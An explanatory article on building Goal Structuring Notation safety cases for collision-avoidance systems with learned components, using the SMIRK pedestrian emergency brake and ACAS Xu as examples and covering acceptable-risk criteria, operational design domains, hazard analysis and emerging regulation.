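# Safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation for collision-avoidance systems that use machine learning

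## Collision avoidance, safety cases and the elements of GSN

A collision-avoidance system detects an object that a vehicle is about to hit and brakes, steers, or tells a pilot which way to turn in time to avoid it. Cars, aircraft, ships and mobile robots all carry such systems. Many of the newer ones use machine learning, which means that engineers train part of the system, usually a neural network, on examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Whoever approves the vehicle has to decide whether the system is safe enough, and can look for reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) lists aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defence among the industries where certification increasingly requires a safety case. Most engineers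 who draw the argument as a diagram use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links claims, reasoning and evidence in a graph.

### From sensor to brake

Roboticists describe an autonomous machine's behaviour as a pattern of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues apply this pattern to self-driving cars and drones in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 expert seminar. They observe that both sensing and decision-making usually rely on machine learning. For collision avoidance, it helps to split "understanding" into recognition and prediction, because recognising a pedestrian and predicting where she will be in three seconds go wrong in different ways. The steps are then sensing, recognising, predicting, deciding, and braking or steering, and almost any of them can use a learned component.

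SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* with a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. They believe this is the first such safety case for a driver-assistance system to be fully open.

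In SMIRK, the radar first detects an object ahead. Conventional code then calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their present motion. If the result is under four seconds, the code passes the latest camera image to a neural network trained to detect pedestrians. If this network finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the image resembles the training data. An autoencoder learns to reproduce images like those it was trained on, so a poor reproduction suggests an unfamiliar image. Hand-written rules add a sanity check, for instance that pedestrians are on the ground, and a final module sends the braking signal, always at full power in the first release. SMIRK therefore predicts a collision before it recognises the object, and it uses machine learning only for recognition, while the rest is conventional software.

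ACAS Xu, the other running example, is the version of the ACAS X aircraft collision-avoidance family for uncrewed aircraft. It chooses its advice by looking up scores in a very large table, and researchers have trained neural networks to stand in for that table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) write in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the certified tables hold the logic used in operation, so the networks are research approximations. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the networks compress an early prototype. The networks have become a popular test case for neural network verification.

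The table's designers treated an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action changes the odds of what happens next, and solved it in advance on a computer. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how the result works in flight. Seven quantities describe the encounter: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time left before they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For every combination on a grid the table holds five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Because the sensors are imprecise, a filter supplies several possible states $s^{(i)}$ with weights $b(s^{(i)})$, and the system picks the advisory with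 the best weighted score $Q$:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)}, a)$$

Prediction has no separate module here, because the advance calculation already worked the likely futures into the scores.

The table held 600 million numbers and took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older certified avionics, which could hold perhaps 120 megabytes. The networks cut the storage by a factor of about a thousand. The version that most researchers study has 45 networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, for a total of about 600,000 trained parameters.

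SMIRK uses machine learning to detect objects, while ACAS Xu uses it to choose advisories, so their safety arguments differ. When SMIRK's detector errs, the system has a wrong description of the scene. In ACAS Xu, the network can give a bad advisory even when the sensors and the filter describe the intruder correctly.

### What a safety case is and where the practice came from

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, a body of evidence, and a rationale that connects the evidence to the claims. The rationale distinguishes a safety case from a folder of test reports. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers arguments about other properties, such as security.

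British industry developed the practice, largely in response to accidents. The nuclear sector had safety cases first, and *Regulatory reform*, a short history by the consultancy Risktec, traces them to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Barrell (1992), then head of Britain's offshore safety regulator, recalled that the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant reshaped the control of major hazards on land. The disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform on 6 July 1988 killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that regulation should oblige the operator to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). The resulting regulations date from 1992, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive reviewed their early effects in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation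 (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

A safety case regime requires operators to explain why their installation is safe, instead of installing what a rulebook lists. They can do this even for technology that no rulebook covers yet. Wagner and Carlan give this flexibility as a reason to use safety cases for autonomous vehicles.

Every safety case covers a particular environment. For a road vehicle, this is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and traffic. Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's ODD very small so that they could finish the whole argument. It is limited to single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings in open green country, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian moving at a steady pace below 15 km/h, and a clear day with the sun overhead. The safety case therefore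 does not cover dusk, rain or two people crossing together.

A vague operational design domain (ODD) is a bigger problem than a small one, because nobody can tell which tests are relevant or when the vehicle has left the conditions the argument covers. The experts at the 2024 seminar called poorly specified and inconsistent ODDs in industry a critical issue. They also wanted a common understanding of how much risk is acceptable when a vehicle leaves its ODD.

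### The elements of GSN

Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how arguments work. The current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), whose third version appeared in May of that year. SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body for safety engineers. The elements that matter for reading a safety case are these:

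| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a sentence that can be true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
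| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for a claim, its wording or a strategy |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below | A claim that the author has deliberately left without an argument |
| Module reference | Rectangle with a small tab at top left | A pointer to a whole argument kept elsewhere |
| Away goal | Rectangle with a line across its lower half | A claim repeated from another module, with that module's name |

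Two kinds of arrow join GSN elements. A "supported by" arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to a supporting goal, strategy or solution, or from a strategy to a supporting goal. An "in context of" arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. Either arrow can also point to an away goal or a module reference. The graph must not contain loops, so no claim can support itself.

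A strategy cannot link directly to a solution, so evidence is always attached to an explicit claim. The rule exists because a solution only names the evidence, for example "Verification test report", and the goal above it has to state what that evidence is supposed to show.

Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to. A speed limit attached to the top goal therefore applies to every test further down without being restated. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

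Modules let separate teams write separate parts of a large argument. An author can bring in a whole argument from another module with a module reference, or a single claim with an away goal. The away goal repeats the claim word for word and leaves the supporting detail in its home module. By using an away goal, the author also asserts that the two contexts agree. For example, if the brake team argued its claim only for dry roads, a driving team whose domain includes rain cannot use that claim.

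### A goal structure for an emergency brake

The domain, hazards and thresholds in the structure below come from SMIRK. The claim about the brakes is added for illustration, because SMIRK's simulator provides ready-made brakes.

- G1, goal: The emergency brake is acceptably safe within its operational design domain.
  - in context of C1, context: ODD specification for rural single-lane roads in clear daylight
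  - supported by S1, strategy: Argument over each hazard in the hazard analysis
    - in context of A1, assumption: The hazard analysis found every credible hazard.
    - supported by G2, goal: The car brakes whenever a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
      - supported by G4, goal: With a collision less than four seconds away, the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
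        - in context of J1, justification: Braking-distance calculations for different speeds support the four-second threshold.
        - supported by Sn1, solution: Verification test report for the pedestrian detector
      - supported by G5, away goal from the module "Vehicle brakes": The brakes apply full force on command.
    - supported by G3, undeveloped goal: The car does not brake when no collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

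The top-level claim is that the emergency brake is acceptably safe in its domain (G1), which is the roads, speeds and weather given in the specification (C1). The argument for G1 is that the system deals with each known hazard (S1), assuming that the hazard analysis missed no credible hazard (A1). The two hazards are missing a pedestrian and ghost braking, so the car must brake whenever a collision is imminent (G2) and must not brake otherwise (G3). A hollow diamond under G3 would show that nobody has argued for this claim yet.

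G2 holds because the detector misses few pedestrians (G4) and the brakes work when commanded (G5). The test report (Sn1) is the evidence for G4, and the brake team's module contains the support for G5. Four seconds is a sensible threshold given the braking distances (J1).

Reading the argument this way also shows that nothing under G2 mentions the radar. In SMIRK, the camera image reaches the detector only after the radar has reported an object, so if the radar misses the pedestrian, the system does not brake, however good the detector is. The structure therefore needs another goal under G2 to cover the radar. SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and that the main benefit is that engineers, assessors and regulators can understand the argument and challenge it.

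Borg and colleagues start their published argument one level below G1. Their top claim is that the learned component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it within the ODD, and they assume that those requirements are correct. They built the argument with AMLAS, a University of York method that supplies GSN templates for machine learning.

### Why the steps support without proving

SCSC defines a "supported by" link as an assertion that the lower claims, taken together, are sufficient to establish the upper one. The reader has to judge whether the author's assertion is right. This is easy when the step is deductive, because true premises then guarantee the conclusion. Wagner and Carlan note that arguments in safety cases are usually inductive, which means that true premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. Rushby (2016) gave the reasons in a talk on assurance cases: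 the world contains random faults and events, people don't fully know the world or their own systems, and their tools and reasoning may be flawed. He concluded that we cannot expect an assurance case to prove its claim.

The argument for the emergency brake has such gaps at several points. The step from hazards to G1 would be close to deductive if the list of hazards were complete, but its completeness is only assumed (A1). The step from Sn1 to G4 generalizes from a finite set of test images to all the pedestrians the car will meet in its domain. In SMIRK's full argument, this step also needs the claims that the test data are sufficient and that the test platform represents the one on which the system will run.

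G4 allows the detector to miss up to 7% while G2 requires braking every time, but G4 is still a good reason to believe G2 because the detector processes many images of the same pedestrian. A car at 70 km/h takes about 2.6 seconds to cover 50 metres, and SMIRK must process at least ten images a second, so the detector has about 25 chances. If misses were independent, five in a row would happen about twice in a million. But they are probably not independent. A pedestrian half hidden in one image is usually still half hidden in the next, and Borg and colleagues found weaker detection of partly hidden people. How strongly G4 supports G2 therefore depends on the correlation between misses, which the 7% figure does not capture.

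### What changes when a component is learned

Conventional software leaves inductive gaps too, but its developers can usually close more of them. For example, SMIRK's rules require it to examine the camera image when a collision is less than four seconds away. This requirement is exact, and a reviewer can find the code that implements it and test that code just above and below the threshold.

"Recognise a pedestrian" has no exact requirement of this kind. People state the requirement in terms of meaning, while a neural network processes pixels, and Troubitsyna and colleagues call the mapping between the two an open challenge. Developers supply a set of labelled images instead of a specification. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes such a data set as at best an incomplete description of the problem. Anything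 missing from the data set is also missing from the requirement, and a reviewer has no independent text that would reveal the omission.

A reviewer also cannot trace a requirement into the finished network, because training spreads the behaviour over a great many numerical weights and no separate group of them handles children or people in dark coats. Code review, a staple of conventional safety evidence, therefore reveals little about how the network behaves. The safety argument must rely on the data, the training process and, above all, tests.

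The errors, finally, are a matter of frequency. A network that does not change in operation gives the same output for the same image every time, so the chance lies in which images arrive. Zhao and colleagues define the error of such a network as

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{f_N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times O_p(x)$$

Here $f_N(x)$ is the network's answer for input $x$, $f(x)$ is the right answer, the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise, and $O_p(x)$ is the probability that $x$ turns up in use. $O_p(x)$ matters for a safety case because it makes the error rate depend on the network's surroundings as well as the network itself. The same detector has different error rates on an empty country road and outside a school, which is one more reason the ODD has to be exact. Weighting by $O_p(x)$ also makes the most important rates hard to estimate, because dangerous failures should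 be rare and a test set contains few of them.

Even an exact error rate would describe only the machine-learning component. Troubitsyna and colleagues regard a "safety metric" for machine learning as a contradiction in terms, because safety is a property of the whole system. Whether a 7% miss rate is dangerous depends on the radar, the brakes, the speed and the driver.

ACAS Xu is an exception in having a specification. Its table gives the intended advice for every point on a grid, so anyone who has the table can check the networks against it point by point, which nobody can do for pedestrians. The other two difficulties remain. When Julian and colleagues trained a network only to match the table's scores as closely as possible, it reproduced the table's turning advisories just 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close and a small error reverses their order.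 When they penalised errors more heavily for lowering the best advisory's score or raising another's, agreement on turns rose to 90–94%. The remaining disagreements need not all be dangerous, but nobody can find them by reading the code.

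## What the top-level safety claim says

The top-level claim in a collision-avoidance safety case is usually some version of "the system is acceptably safe to operate in its operational design domain (ODD)", like goal G1 for the emergency brake. Almost every word in this claim needs a more precise definition.

"The system" can mean a whole vehicle or one part of it. SMIRK's published case covers only the learned detector, while a claim about a driverless shuttle has to cover its brakes, its other sensors and any remote staff who help when it gets stuck. "Safe" requires a decision about which harms count. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from the motor-industry body MISRA, counts only harm to people. "To operate" needs a time period. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026)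 provides GSN templates for whole autonomous systems, and their top claim covers the system's entire operational life.

The hardest word to define in the claim is "acceptably". Hawkins and colleagues give the top goal a context element for the definition of "sufficiently safe", and they call for a separate argument that the definition is acceptable. They leave the definition open because researchers are still working on how people perceive the risks of autonomy and which trade-offs are ethical.

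### Four definitions of acceptable risk

Carmakers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the phrase to definitions in ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. In that standard, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. The definitions go no further, so an engineer still doesn't know how many collisions are too many.

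British safety law has long required whoever creates a risk to make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means taking every further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses "acceptably safe" to mean that the system meets its safety requirements well enough for the responsible people to sign it off. This typically includes showing that the risk is both tolerable and ALARP. ALARP alone is not enough because developers can take every reasonable measure and still leave too much risk. For example, a state-of-the-art sign recogniser might misread one stop sign in 200, and a car that relied on it would regularly fail to give way.

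Comparing the system with human drivers gives a limit that most people understand, but the limit depends on which drivers are chosen. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, describes three standards that official law-reform bodies considered: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Everyone those bodies consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The third standard is lower than it sounds, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

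To make the comparison, an analyst needs an estimate of risk over the whole ODD. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) builds it up from scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Written as a sum, the estimate is

$$R = \sum_{s \in \text{ODD}} E(s)\,P(s)\,C(s)$$

where $E(s)$ is how often scenario $s$ occurs, $P(s)$ is the probability of a crash in it, and $C(s)$ is the severity of the crash. If $R$ is lower for the system than for human drivers, engineers call the result a positive risk balance.

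A numerical target fixes the permitted risk in advance. It can be based on the death rate that people already face, to which the system may add only a negligible amount, or on the record of comparable systems in service, if any exist. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a working detector fails to recognise a pedestrian. It lists several such rationales for the permitted risk, including ALARP and positive risk balance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how the developer then chooses a benchmark, derives from it an acceptance criterion for a particular harm, and translates that criterion into pass/fail test targets.

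The Department for Transport considered a numerical target but decided against it. Early fleets are too small to give statistically significant results, and collision rates vary between types of road. Collision statistics are also available only once the vehicles are in use, which is too late to inform the decision to authorise them. The department's draft principles instead describe behaviour that developers can demonstrate before launch, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department reasons that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a fleet, be as safe as those drivers. Only operating data can confirm this, because a vehicle might drive smoothly and predictably in every test and still have rare failures that no careful driver would have.

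### Safer on average, worse for children

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Suppose human drivers in a town injure 90 adults and 10 children over a certain distance, and an automated fleet would injure 40 adults and 20 children over the same distance because its detector misses children more often. Suppose also that adding pictures of children to the training data would prevent half the children's injuries at little cost.

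| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer injuries than human drivers | Pass: 60 against 100 |
| Numerical target of at most 70 injuries | Pass |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Fail: a cheap improvement remains |
| No disproportionate increase in risk for any group | Fail: injuries to children double |

The risk is "unreasonable" if society would not accept this trade-off, and ISO 26262 does not specify whether it would. The last criterion comes from principle 6 of the British draft.

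The figures are invented, but detectors have shown this weakness. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports tests of eight pedestrian detectors on four data sets. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the average gap was 20 percentage points. Newer detectors may do better, and a miss in one image need not lead to a collision. Still, an overall score can hide a gap this large. If one pedestrian in 20 in a test set is a child, a detector that misses 6% of adults and 26% of children misses exactly 7% overall, which meets the limit in SMIRK's requirement. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection also varies with a pedestrian's pose, and that hiding the lower body reduces it more than hiding the head or upper body.

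*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a lower net risk than human drivers is not enough, for reasons including negligence, the transfer of risk from some people to others, and equity. Principle 6 addresses equity but does not quantify "disproportionate". Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers who described their firm's response to the consultation, objected that vehicles need only "seek to" minimise risk. They also found principle 7's duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users weaker than the careful-driver standard.

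### Arguing for two criteria at once

Safety researchers have proposed writing two criteria into the argument and supporting each separately. Their example is automated guided vehicles, which carry materials around factories. Today's vehicles keep people safe without machine learning, but they are inflexible. A forklift driver keeps going if a person nearby has noticed the truck and is waving it through, and otherwise slows down. An automated vehicle would need a neural network to recognise that gesture. The dangerous error is detecting a gesture that nobody made, because the vehicle would then keep driving towards the person.

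In the proposed argument, the claim that the network is sufficiently safe rests on two goals. The first is that the network falsely detects the signal in at most one of $N$ cases, where $N$ comes from a comparison with human-operated vehicles. The second is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Tests on fresh, representative data support the first goal. Records of how the developers built and improved the network support the second, for instance by showing that they kept searching for better training settings until the gains levelled off. The specification and checks that the robot is still working in the conditions it was tested for are relevant to both goals.

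Because a test set is only a sample, the numerical goal also needs a confidence level. The worked example allows a probability of at most 0.0001 of confirming the target when the network actually misses it. If the test cases are independent and the network makes no false detection in any of them, the number of cases $n$ must satisfy

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{n} \le 0.0001$$

which gives $n \approx 9.2N$. For a target of one in 10,000, the developers would need about 92,000 test cases without a single error.

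With two goals, a developer cannot substitute hard work for meeting the limit, or stop at the limit while a cheap improvement remains. But the ALARP goal is harder to judge for machine learning than for older technology, because engineers know less about which measures work. The two goals also don't fully solve the problem with children. In the town above, the ALARP goal requires a fix only because the remedy is cheap. If no reasonable measure helped, both goals would hold and children would still face twice the risk. To prevent this, a safety case needs another goal for the risk to each group.

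### What counts as a collision

On the road, a collision means physical contact, which analysts can count. They must include collisions that the system causes indirectly, such as when a car brakes for an object that isn't there and is hit from behind.

Airliners collide so rarely that counting collisions would reveal almost nothing about a new system. Aviation analysts count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead. By the usual definition, an NMAC occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Analysts then compare the same encounters with and without the collision-avoidance system:

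$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC without the system. With the system, 6 of those 100 still do, and its advice turns 4 previously harmless encounters into NMACs. The risk ratio is 10/100, or 0.1. Like the comparison with human drivers, this is an average in which benefits to some outweigh harm to others, so a safety case should report the 4 induced NMACs separately. The ratio is also only relative, and the actual number of collisions depends on how often aircraft meet in the airspace.

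Ships take minutes to turn or stop, so navigators look at the closest point of approach, which is how near two ships will come if both hold their course and speed. SMIRK calculates time to collision on the same assumption. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the other ship's relative position and $\mathbf{v}$ its relative velocity, the time to closest approach $t$ and the distance $d$ at that time are

$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad d = |\mathbf{r} + t\mathbf{v}|$$

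A ship 6 nautical miles ahead and 0.3 to one side, closing at 24 knots on a parallel course, will pass 0.3 nautical miles away in 15 minutes. The international collision regulations of 1972 require action that lets ships pass at a "safe distance" but give no figure, so the safety case has to specify one and justify it for the ships, waters and visibility in question.

The regulations also govern conduct. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, each turns to starboard, and when two are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way. An autonomous ship that met another head-on and turned to port might pass with plenty of room and still break the rule that the other ship's officers were relying on. A claim about ships therefore needs a goal for conduct as well as one for distance. The International Maritime Organization has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. Its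 2025 timetable scheduled a voluntary version to be adopted in May 2026 and a mandatory one to enter into force in 2032.

### Who requires a safety case

For road vehicles, the demand for a safety case came first from industry standards. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) notes that compliance with ISO 26262 requires a safety case, and that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, prescribes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must contain. ISO 21448 (2022) provides the acceptance criteria described above. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the assurance argument for it. Such standards are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

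On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules have two versions for different legal systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, and says a manufacturer must present a safety case to help show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

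A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* on GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of regulatory documents. Assessors will therefore have fewer fixed tests to rely on if an argument is weak. The details are not settled, and a British paper of September 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The new rules exclude driver-assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they would not cover an emergency brake like SMIRK's.

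Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. This national decision is additional to type approval, the technical approval in which assessors apply the UN regulation and its safety case. The principles must be written to aim for safety at least equivalent to that of "careful and competent" human drivers, and the draft of June 2026 sets the standard at exactly that level. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence found it too low for machines that never tire, while others considered it a balance between safety and early deployment. The consultation closed in September. In October, techUK, a technology trade association that supports the standard, noted in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the Department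 for Transport still had to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final text.

The United States is placing more emphasis on tests. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to an opinion article in Streetsblog. The agency expects to identify driving competencies that objective, repeatable tests can check. It is also taking comments until July 2027 on separate voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The formal proposal it issued in October 2026 concerned lighting, and Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) listed a workshop on automated driving regulation for 1–2 December.

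### When a narrow domain makes the claim true

A developer can make almost any top-level claim true by shrinking the ODD. A car that may drive itself only at walking pace in an empty car park meets every criterion above, but its safety claim gives little assurance to someone who encounters the car on a street.

A narrow ODD can also distort the comparison with human drivers. Suppose human drivers injure 10 people per 100 million kilometres nationally, but only 2 on the quiet, dry roads that make up the ODD. A system that injures 4 over the same distance in the ODD has less than half the national injury rate, but twice the rate of the drivers it would replace. To prevent this distortion, Principle 10 of the British draft requires comparisons with human drivers in comparable locations and circumstances. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that the European Union's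 2022 regulation on automated driving ties its acceptance criteria to the ODD, while the older UN Regulation No. 157 does not.

The larger gap is what happens outside the ODD. If $p$ is the share of operating time that the vehicle spends outside it while still driving itself, then

$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-p)\,R_{\text{in}} + p\,R_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose a vehicle causes one injury per million hours inside its ODD and one per thousand hours outside it. If it spends 0.5% of its time outside, it causes about six injuries per million hours, five of them outside. A safety case that covered only the ODD could be correct and still leave out five-sixths of the risk. Narrowing the ODD lowers $R_{\text{in}}$ but usually raises $p$, because the vehicle reaches the ODD's limits more often.

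Hawkins and colleagues therefore divide their top-level argument into operation inside and outside the defined conditions. Applied to a driverless shuttle, and with their requirements for the outside branch condensed into two goals, the structure looks like this:

- T0, goal: The shuttle is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
  - in context of C0, context: Definition of "sufficiently safe"
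  - supported by S0, strategy: Argument over operation inside and outside the ODD
    - in context of C1, context: ODD specification
    - supported by T1, goal: The shuttle is sufficiently safe inside its ODD.
    - supported by T2, goal: The shuttle remains sufficiently safe when it is outside its ODD.
      - supported by T3, goal: The shuttle recognises the limits of its ODD correctly and in time.
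      - supported by T4, goal: When it leaves its ODD, the shuttle follows a strategy that minimises risk.

T3 is hard to support because an ODD may use terms that the vehicle cannot measure. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow, and has to decide when sleet has become snow. A car with a limit on rainfall might use the fast setting of its automatic wipers as a proxy, which is acceptable if the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit. Designers can also add a margin for noisy and delayed readings, for example by setting a limit of 12 km/h for a drone that is safe in winds of up to 15 km/h. If the vehicle uses a neural network to judge fog or snow, T3 has the same weaknesses as any other claim about a learned component.

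T4 depends on the vehicle and the situation. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car cannot stop a flash flood. Handing control to a person also carries risks. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that is allowed to navigate by itself only where the channel is wide enough. As the channel narrows, the ship could keep control too long or hand over to the crew before they are ready.

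The new UN regulation also allows the system to be active only within conditions of use that the manufacturer defines, as All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* explains. Under Principle 9 of the British draft, a vehicle should also have a strategy for when it risks exceeding its limits. In autumn 2026, the experts working on the UN rules were still discussing what a vehicle should do and record after it leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

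Staying inside the ODD is not enough either, because a vehicle can meet situations there that its developers may never have considered. The article in Streetsblog describes one, in which a police officer waves traffic through against the signals. This can happen when the road, speed and weather are all within the specification. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, so T1 depends on how well the developers searched for the dangerous ones.

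## From collision hazards to requirements on the learned component

The claim that "the emergency brake is acceptably safe in its operational design domain (ODD)" is too general to test. Engineers make it specific with a hazard analysis, in which they list the dangerous states the system could get into and the possible causes of each. A hazard comes before an accident and doesn't always lead to one. For example, a car that heads for a pedestrian without braking is in a hazardous state, even if the driver then brakes in time or the pedestrian jumps clear.

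Each hazard becomes a goal in the safety case, of the form "the system keeps this hazard under control". Engineers then trace the hazard back through the system. With SMIRK, the car hits a pedestrian if the brakes get no signal, which happens if the detector finds nobody in the image, so the detector needs a requirement about finding people. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires the analysis to identify the specific failures of a learned component that can contribute to a hazard. The analysis must also consider the rest of the system, because a backup sensor or an attentive driver can reduce what the component has to achieve.

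### Hazards, components or scenarios

A safety case can also divide the top-level claim by component, with separate claims that the radar, the detector and the brakes work. This suits a company in which separate teams write separate modules. But a system can be dangerous even when every part meets its own specification, for example if the radar first reports objects at 60 metres and the detector's developers assumed 80. Changing one component can also reduce one hazard while increasing another. A more sensitive pedestrian detector misses fewer people but causes more ghost braking, and a single goal that "the detector works" hides this trade-off.

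Dividing the claim by scenario gives goals that are easy to test, such as "the car stops for a child who walks out from the left", but there are many scenarios. SMIRK's developers divided the pedestrian's position, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, into a few broad classes each. Even in their tiny ODD, this gave 2,430 combinations.

An argument divided by hazard has far fewer branches, and each one concerns something that can hurt people. Its weak point is the list of hazards, which the emergency-brake structure assumes is complete (A1). The three divisions can also be combined, with hazards at the top, component requirements below them and scenarios as tests at the bottom. SMIRK's developers worked in roughly this order.

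### Faults and insufficiencies

A car can miss a pedestrian because of a fault, such as a loose camera cable, a memory error that corrupts the network's weights, or a programming mistake in the braking code. ISO 26262 covers such faults. The car can also miss a pedestrian when every part works as designed, because the network never learned to recognise someone in that pose or light. ISO 21448 covers this case. Engineers call the network's limitation a functional insufficiency and the pose or light the triggering condition.

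Hardware failures and a neural network's errors need different remedies. Hardware tends to fail at random, so a second copy of a part is likely to keep working when the first one breaks. But a second copy of a neural network would miss the same pedestrian in the same image, and so would the network in every other car of the same model. Developers therefore have to look for triggering conditions. Under ISO 21448, they test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter those that remain undiscovered.

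A safety case needs an argument for each kind of failure, but authors often write only one. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) covers only insufficiencies in its stop-sign detector example, assuming that another part of the safety case deals with hardware failures and computing-platform faults.

Some problems fall under both standards. A camera lens gets scratched with age, which is a hardware problem, but whether the car then fails to detect pedestrians depends on how well the network handles images from a scratched lens. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires its detector to keep working despite a defined set of failures elsewhere in the car. The team that analyses faults must give that set to the team that trains the network.

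### SMIRK's hazards

SMIRK's ODD, described in the first section, is a country road in clear daylight with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The full specification also requires that the sensors be free of dirt and that the pedestrian either stand still or move at a constant speed in a constant direction. The last condition greatly simplifies the argument because SMIRK's assumption of constant motion then holds for the pedestrian.

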